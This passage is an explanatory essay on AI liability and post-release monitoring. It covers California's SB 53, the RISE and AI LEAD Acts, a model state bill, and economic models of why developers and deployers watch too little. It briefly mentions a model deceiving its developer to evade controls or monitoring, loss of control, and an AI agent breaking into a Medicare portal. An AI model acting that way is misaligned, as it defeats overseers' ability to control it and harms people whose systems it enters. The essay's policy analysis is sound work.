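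The revised rules treat deployers quite differently. Crenshaw complains that a deployer would have to name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, and that the rules would presume it knows where its vendor got that data. He calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers. The presumption is hard on a small landlord, but it gives the landlord a reason to ask before signing. A similar presumption for component makers, based on what they had reason to know, would stop them from benefiting by not asking. The legislature would probably have to add it, since the statute expressly requires actual knowledge.

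### California's reports to the state

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It concerns the most powerful models and puts no monitoring duties on deployers. As the legislature passed it in 2025, it covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

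A covered developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

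A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also report, but only large ones face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

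These triggers are so high that no number of unfair tenant scores would meet them. The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare portal probably wouldn't have been reportable either, because nobody was hurt and the harm was far from catastrophic. The fourth trigger is the most useful for prevention, since it doesn't require an injury. It also covers behaviour that only the developer is likely to see, sometimes in an unreleased model.

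The reports go to the state, not to deployers. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the office is to publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality is reasonable for a report that describes how to steal a model, but a hospital using a model that had deceived its developer might hear nothing unless the developer chose to tell it. The office can, however, compare incidents from competing companies that would not share them with each other, and members of the public can also report to it.

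The 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, which would seem to reward companies for not looking. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer can be penalised for not following its own framework, so if it promises to search its agents' logs every week and doesn't, it breaks the law even if the logs contained no incidents. But each developer decides what to promise, so a cautious one may promise little.

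### The RISE Act: protection in exchange for disclosure

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (S. 2081) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI's errors when a "learned professional" uses the AI to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed person, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who exercises independent judgment and owes the client a duty of care. The immunity resembles the learned intermediary doctrine but goes much further. A drug maker that warns doctors can still be liable for a badly made drug, while the bill would cover AI errors whatever their cause, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct.

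To qualify for the immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the AI's behaviour, including system prompts. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

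The bill gives the developer 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the AI fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after that date.

Suppose 3,000 law firms use an AI tool that lists the filing deadlines in court orders. The tool begins to miss deadlines that appear in footnotes. On 1 March the developer's support staff connect several complaints and realise what is wrong, but the developer publishes nothing. On 20 March a lawyer misses a deadline because of the tool, and her client loses a claim worth $80,000. The same thing happens to another lawyer's client on 10 April.

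| What the developer did | Client harmed on 20 March | Client harmed on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered the fault on 1 March and published nothing | Immune, unless it was reckless | Liable under ordinary law, if an update would have prevented the harm |
| Discovered it on 1 March and updated its documents by 31 March | Immune, unless it was reckless | Immune, unless it was reckless |
| Never connected the complaints | Immune, unless it was reckless | Immune, unless it was reckless |

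In the last row, the developer had all the complaints, but nobody read them together. The 30 days start at discovery, and the bill doesn't require the developer to search. The model card has to describe how the company detects errors, at least as rigorously as its competitors describe theirs, but a company could meet that requirement by thoroughly describing a weak system. A court might eventually call it reckless to ignore hundreds of similar complaints, but would be less likely to do so for a dozen.

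The bill gives developers less reason to avoid looking for faults than it first appears, because a developer that finds one can keep its immunity by adding a sentence to its documents. The bill doesn't require it to repair the fault. A developer might therefore be willing to look for faults but leave 3,000 law firms to work around them. The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to notify those firms directly, whereas Colorado does require direct notice.

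Supporters have a decent case. According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability keeps useful AI out of medicine and law, and professionals can't choose tools sensibly while developers reveal so little. Developers' scores in the transparency index suggest the second point is right. Few companies publish their system prompts voluntarily, and immunity would give them a strong reason to. A lawyer can also check a court order herself, and her client can sue her if she doesn't.

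The objection is that somebody has to pay even when the professional did nothing wrong. If a lawyer checks the tool's answers with reasonable care and still misses the footnote, she may not be negligent. In that case the developer would still be immune, and the client would bear the whole $80,000 loss. This will happen more often as the AI's errors become more convincing. An employed doctor also can't demand a better model card from a company that sells to her hospital. Some of the bill's distinctions also produce strange results. If an unlicensed assistant at the law firm had used the tool without a lawyer, the developer might have no immunity for the same missed deadline.

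### The AI LEAD Act: developers first

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, on 29 September 2025. In contrast, this bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects, for which developers would be strictly liable. Purely financial harm would qualify, so both the law firms' clients and a resident who lost rent support because of a wrong deadline could sue.

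A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected, or if it intentionally misused the system and this caused the harm. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the federal case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money. Developers couldn't use contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

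The last rule for deployers gives a hospital a reason to ask whether a supplier is solvent and insured before it buys, because the hospital might be held liable if the supplier disappears. The hospital has less reason to monitor the system afterwards. If it uses an alarm exactly as the maker intended and never notices that the alarm misses most cases, the federal claim is against the maker. The hospital could still be liable under state malpractice law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

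The bill is also less strict than it appears about risks discovered after release. To win on a failure to warn, the injured person must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control". This test suits physical goods, but for downloaded weights it would seem to exclude anything the developer learned after the download. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, an injured person could argue that the product never left its control, and the developer would answer that it did so when the service was sold. The bill doesn't settle this. It counts testing and auditing as part of a product's design, so a company that tested carelessly before release could be liable, but it contains no express duty to keep monitoring the product afterward.

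| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would usually answer for an AI's error | The professional who used it | The developer |
| What could change this | The developer is reckless, or doesn't keep its documents current | The deployer modifies or misuses the system, or the developer can't pay |
| Danger discovered after release | Update the documents within 30 days or risk losing immunity | No express duty |
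| Searching for dangers after release | No duty | No express duty |
| State law | Blocks state claims where the developer is immune | Survives unless it conflicts, and can be stronger |

The AI LEAD Act's findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots and argue that liability would push developers to make safer products. Its supporters can point out that the developer chooses the training data and the tests, and that a small business can't inspect a model it rents. The Act would also spare an injured person from having to work out which of several companies caused the fault before suing.

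Critics can reply that strict liability for something as unpredictable as a language model would be hard to insure, and that small developers might give up before Google did. The bill would apply to harm from before it became law, so companies would face claims they had no chance to prepare for. It also counts the "distortion of a person's behavior" in a highly offensive way as harm, which would be hard to measure. For monitoring, the most serious objection is that the bill puts nearly all the pressure on the developer, when the deployer is often the first to see the injury.

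Neither bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee when its sponsors introduced it. The RISE Act was to take effect on 1 December 2025, a year ago. After the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a senator would have to reintroduce either bill for it to be considered.

### A model bill that counts monitoring

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for states to copy. It goes further than either federal bill on what happens after a model's release. A court deciding whether a powerful model was defective would have to consider whether the developer and the other companies involved monitored the model's behaviour, had channels for reports of harm or near misses, and investigated in time. An injured person could use a company's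 failure to monitor as evidence.

Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm could each be liable for the full amount, which they would then divide among themselves. One factor in the division would be each company's access to information about the model's behaviour and risks. Because access counts, and not only knowledge, a developer that stored the logs would not reduce its share by leaving them unread. It might still try to reduce its share by giving up the logs, for instance by offering every customer zero data retention.

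Tsalidis's draft would require developers to keep records, including logs of the model's behaviour and incident reports, for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume the records would have hurt its case. That gives developers a strong incentive to comply, but keeping every conversation for six years would make the privacy problems of today's 30-day logs much worse. The draft requires records "sufficient to establish" how the company monitored and controlled the model, so counts, test results and a few reproduced failures might be enough. It doesn't explain how a developer could keep logs for a model that other people have downloaded.

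## Why developers and deployers may each watch too little

The RISE Act would leave most of the cost of an AI's errors with professionals and their clients, while the AI LEAD Act would move most of it to developers. Economists who study accidents have a principle for choosing between such rules. In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, the law should hold liable the one that could do so at lower cost.

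In an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) argue that if bargaining cost nothing, the two parties would agree that the one with the cheaper precaution should take it, regardless of the law. They usually can't bargain before an accident, so a court should put the cost of the accident on the party that would have agreed to take the precaution. Economists call that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

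Some AI faults fit this principle well. The software firm can replace an outdated library of rules in minutes. But if the model invents deadlines in every customer's product, one correction by the developer takes less work than thousands of workarounds.

Other cases are harder because people disagree about who can take precautions more cheaply. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reads DeVries, a case about asbestos parts in Navy equipment, as treating the equipment maker as the cheapest cost avoider. She suggests that an AI developer may likewise have to guard against what its customers add to a model. But Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, applied the same principle and identified the parts maker instead.

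Sometimes the cheapest way to prevent accidents may be for both parties to take care, as when a driver slows down and a pedestrian looks before crossing. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both of them exactly the right incentives. The driver and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole cost of accidents in order to drive or walk no more than is worthwhile.

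If the law makes a developer and a deployer each pay a fixed share of the harm they together cause a third person, each saves only that share by preventing the harm, so both take too little care. A negligence rule can avoid this in theory, because a company that is careless while the other is careful has to pay for everything. But a court then has to know how much care is enough, and nobody has settled that for monitoring AI. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that negligence rules give both sides efficient incentives only under unrealistically ideal conditions. He would divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident.

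*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to the AI supply chain and warns that any company with nothing to lose from a failure will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, the person who approves an AI agent's last step can be liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error isn't.

### A fault in one conversation in 100,000

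Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and 500 deployers each handle 20,000 conversations a month. One deployer can expect 0.2 cases a month, with about an 18% chance of having any. Together, the deployers can expect 100 cases a month.

Someone still has to recognise these cases. Suppose deployers recognise 30% of them from what happens afterwards, such as a refused claim, while the developer recognises only 5% from the transcripts.

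| Who is looking | Cases recognised in a month |
|---|---|
| One deployer | 0.06, or about one every 17 months |
| The developer, with every transcript | 5 |
| All 500 deployers, if they pool their reports | 30 |

A deployer is six times as likely as the developer to recognise any given case. But it would wait more than a year for its first one and would probably take it for a fluke, as hospitals did with single Therac-25 burns. The developer's five cases might reveal a pattern, but it has to find them among 10 million conversations. If its software wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, its staff would have about 1,000 false alarms to check.

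Pooling reports works only if enough deployers take part. If one in ten sends reports, the developer receives three cases a month, fewer than it finds by itself. If about one in six takes part, the developer receives as many cases from deployers as it finds by itself.

The reports also make the developer's own search easier, because it knows what to look for in the transcripts once it has a few examples. If that raised its recognition rate from 5% to 40%, it would find 40 cases a month and could tell each deployer which users to contact. The cheapest arrangement is then for deployers to notice the first cases and for the developer to find the rest, so neither is the cheapest cost avoider for the whole job.

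In standard models of accidents, one party's care affects the other only by changing the expected harm. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002) study cases where it also changes what the other party must spend on care. A developer that labels every answer with the model version makes the deployer's monitoring cheaper, while a deployer that insists on zero data retention makes the developer's monitoring more expensive.

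### Why neither company pays for it

A deployer that cares only about money will watch for a fault if p × s × h is greater than c, where:

- p is the chance that watching detects the fault in time to prevent the harm
- s is the share of the harm to its own users that it would have to pay for
- h is that harm
- c is the cost of watching

Suppose p is 0.5, s is 0.5, h is $40,000 and c is $15,000. Watching would cost the deployer $15,000 and save it an average of $10,000 in payments to injured users, so it doesn't watch.

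This decision hurts the deployer's users, since watching would spare them $20,000 of harm on average. It hurts other companies' users much more, because a deployer that found the fault could tell the developer, who could then correct the model for everyone. Suppose the correction would spare those other users $100,000 of harm. Watching would then be worth 0.5 × $140,000, or $70,000, to everyone together, and would cost only $15,000.

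The deployer watches too little partly because it pays for only half the harm to its own users. Schäfer and Schönenberger list several reasons why a company may pay less than the full amount. The injured people may not know who was responsible, their own insurance may already have covered them, or each loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. A resident who loses one month's rent support, for example, is unlikely to hire a lawyer. The textbook remedy is to increase the damages for those who do sue, doubling the award if only half of the victims sue. The deployer would then save $20,000 by watching, so it would watch.

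Higher damages don't solve the rest of the problem, because the deployer normally owes nothing to other companies' users. If watching cost $25,000, even a deployer that paid for all the harm to its own users would choose not to watch, although watching would benefit everyone together by far more than it cost.

The developer may also choose not to watch. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finding the fault in the transcripts, and would have to pay for a tenth of the $140,000 total harm, because most injured people would sue the deployer they dealt with. Watching would save the developer $2,800 on average. If watching costs $10,000, the developer won't do it, even though it would reduce the total expected harm by $28,000.

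In principle, the two companies could make a deal. If the deployer watched, the developer would save 0.5 × 0.1 × $140,000, or $7,000, in liability. The deployer needs only another $5,000 to make watching worthwhile. The developer could therefore offer a $6,000 discount to a deployer that agreed to watch, and both would be better off.

Such deals are harder to make with 500 deployers. Each would prefer that another customer look for faults, since it would get the corrected model anyway. The developer also can't easily tell whether a deployer that reports no faults has looked for any.

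Competition could help, because people avoid companies that harm them. Shavell uses restaurants to explain when this works. If diners know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, a dirty kitchen loses customers, so restaurants take care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant can't charge more, and standards stay low. A city choosing an assistant is closer to the second situation, since developers publish little about how their models behave after release.

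### When looking creates evidence

Watching AI behavior may carry a legal cost in addition to the cost of things like staff and software. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

A company that looks for harm creates a record that an injured person's lawyer can use to show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a punishment. The company can cite the same record as evidence that it was careful, but it can't know in advance which use will matter more to a jury.

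Suppose a deployer has to pay for 80% of the harm to its users. Watching the AI costs it $15,000 and saves it $16,000 in payments for harm, so it watches. If its lawyers expect the records from watching to add $3,000 to its legal costs on average, it will stop.

Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure alone can make any company reluctant to test its products, but he thinks the problem may be worse for AI. Regulators can penalise makers of many other dangerous products for failing to test them or disclose their risks, while AI developers face little comparable regulation. Much of the expertise is also inside AI companies, so the public depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well.

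Strict liability would give a company even more reason to avoid creating evidence that its product caused an injury, because the injured person would still have to prove causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If somebody uses downloaded weights for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used, whereas an API could have logged it. A negligence rule, unlike strict liability, would counter the incentive to avoid evidence by letting a court hold the choice of a riskier release against the developer.

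Sharkey is more optimistic, arguing that liability brings out information. Clinical trials can't reveal every danger of a drug, but the threat of lawsuits gives its maker a reason to keep studying it after approval and update the warnings. Regulators can then use what the maker and the lawsuits uncover. Lawsuits against OpenAI have already put allegations about its internal decisions on the public record, including one that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

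These arguments are partly compatible, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it already has, while the fear of lawsuits affects whether it creates them. Sharkey's best example favours her case because drug makers have a separate legal duty to watch for new dangers, so it shows what liability can do alongside such a duty. She wants AI to have both regulation and liability eventually. Ramakrishnan's case rests on incentives and experience with toxic substances, not on measurements of what AI companies do. The effect he describes is plausible, but nobody knows yet how large it is.

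### Duties to look, protected reports, audits and insurance

A duty to look for harm makes not looking costly too. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it wrongfully injured someone and hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm. In the first deployer example, watching cost $5,000 more than it saved. If not watching also carried an expected penalty of $6,000, the deployer would watch.

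It is hard to define what counts as monitoring. A rule requiring a company to read 200 conversations a month would be easy to check, but an employee could skim them in an afternoon and learn nothing. Extra damages depend on somebody winning a lawsuit, and they do little to deter a company that can't pay them.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the payment problem with a developer whose assets are worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason to, because a jury might excuse it if it had been careful. A five-person firm can have the same problem with damages of only a few thousand dollars.

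He suggests making directors personally liable in some of these cases, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He concludes that independent experts or officials need the legal power to check that developers are investigating risks before anyone is hurt.

Protected reporting addresses the fear of creating evidence. A law could let a deployer report a fault to the developer or a regulator, and stop an injured person from using that report against the deployer in court. This would remove the $3,000 legal cost, and the deployer that pays for 80% of the harm would start watching again. The deployer that pays for half would still not watch, because it has too little to gain. The protection should cover only the report, not the complaints and logs behind it, or a company could hide its evidence by reporting it. It would also be sensible to end the protection if the company doesn't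 fix the fault.

An audit is more useful when companies claim to watch but don't. Cost limits how often auditors can visit. If they inspected one deployer in 20, the penalty for not watching would have to exceed $100,000 to make up the $5,000 shortfall. A small firm might not have that much.

Ramakrishnan points out that independent evaluators of the largest developers currently depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their systems, so they have a strong reason not to upset them. Many of the evaluators' staff used to work for these companies, and some probably still own shares in them. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent. But an auditor at the developer's office would still see only transcripts, not refused claims, so it would also need the deployers' reports.

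Insurance can make the problem worse. If an insurer pays for all the harm, the deployer has no financial reason to watch. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually respond by making the customer pay part of each loss. Colorado's ban on indemnities doesn't prevent moral hazard, because companies there can still buy insurance.

An insurer could also have more reason to pay for monitoring than any single deployer. Suppose one insurer covers all the deployers whose users would suffer the $140,000 of harm, and it would have to pay for half. One deployer's monitoring would save the insurer 0.5 × 0.5 × $140,000, or $35,000. The insurer could pay the whole $15,000 cost and still save $20,000, or it could charge lower premiums to deployers that shared their reports. Either approach depends on the insurer being able to tell real monitoring from paperwork. Covering so many deployers of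 one model is also risky, because a single bad update could produce claims from all of them at once.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A legislature that wants developers and deployers to take more care also has to decide which of them to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this choice with a mathematical game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist could be the software firm behind the benefits assistant.

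First, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. They agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product's safety from zero to a level b₀, and the specialist raises it to b₁. Either company can pull out, in which case both get nothing. With revenue r, the developer's share d, and cost factors c₀ and c₁, their profits are:

- Developer: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²
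- Specialist: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Both earn more if the finished product is safer, but each pays for its own contribution, and doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
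|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the developer finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The weak minimum lowers safety from the unregulated level of 0.5 to 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it contributes nothing, and the specialist does all the work and earns almost nothing. If the two companies can renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit, the developer contributes almost as much as before but takes about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is still 0.49. The loss of safety is small in this example, and a minimum of 0.5 or higher can't reduce safety.

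Safety minimums for both companies double the safety level and leave both better off. Each company would gain if the other did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so, and regulation makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the specialist alone reduces safety, and some pair of modest minimums on both companies raises safety and profits.

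The proofs depend on the quadratic costs and on revenue rising steadily with safety. They also require that the developer moves first, knowing how the specialist will respond, and that both companies obey the minimums perfectly. Customers may not notice extra safety and so may not pay for it, as with Shavell's restaurants.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, changes some of these assumptions and finds no backfiring. The model has one developer and several competing firms that use its AI. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and safety data reduces accidents by less as they collect more of it. A minimum safety requirement for either side raises safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and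 bargaining directly.

So regulating deployers doesn't always backfire, but lawmakers should check whether it would. The models' results are more similar for the developer. In Tsoy's model too, an unregulated developer may invest too little in safety, because the access fees it negotiates don't fully repay it for the value its safety work creates for the firms.

Both models are about making a product safer, not monitoring it after release. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out, so the developer can stop contributing. Some monitoring can be replaced in the same way. If the law made every deployer test each new version of a model, the developer might do fewer tests of its own. Reports of refused claims are different because they help the developer find more cases in its transcripts. A developer that received more reports might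 search more.

The assumption that everyone fully obeys the rule is also doubtful for monitoring. A regulator can easily check whether a deployer has a monitoring plan, but not whether anyone reads the results. If the developer monitored less because its deployers had such plans, and the deployers only filled in the forms, the rule would reduce the total amount of monitoring.
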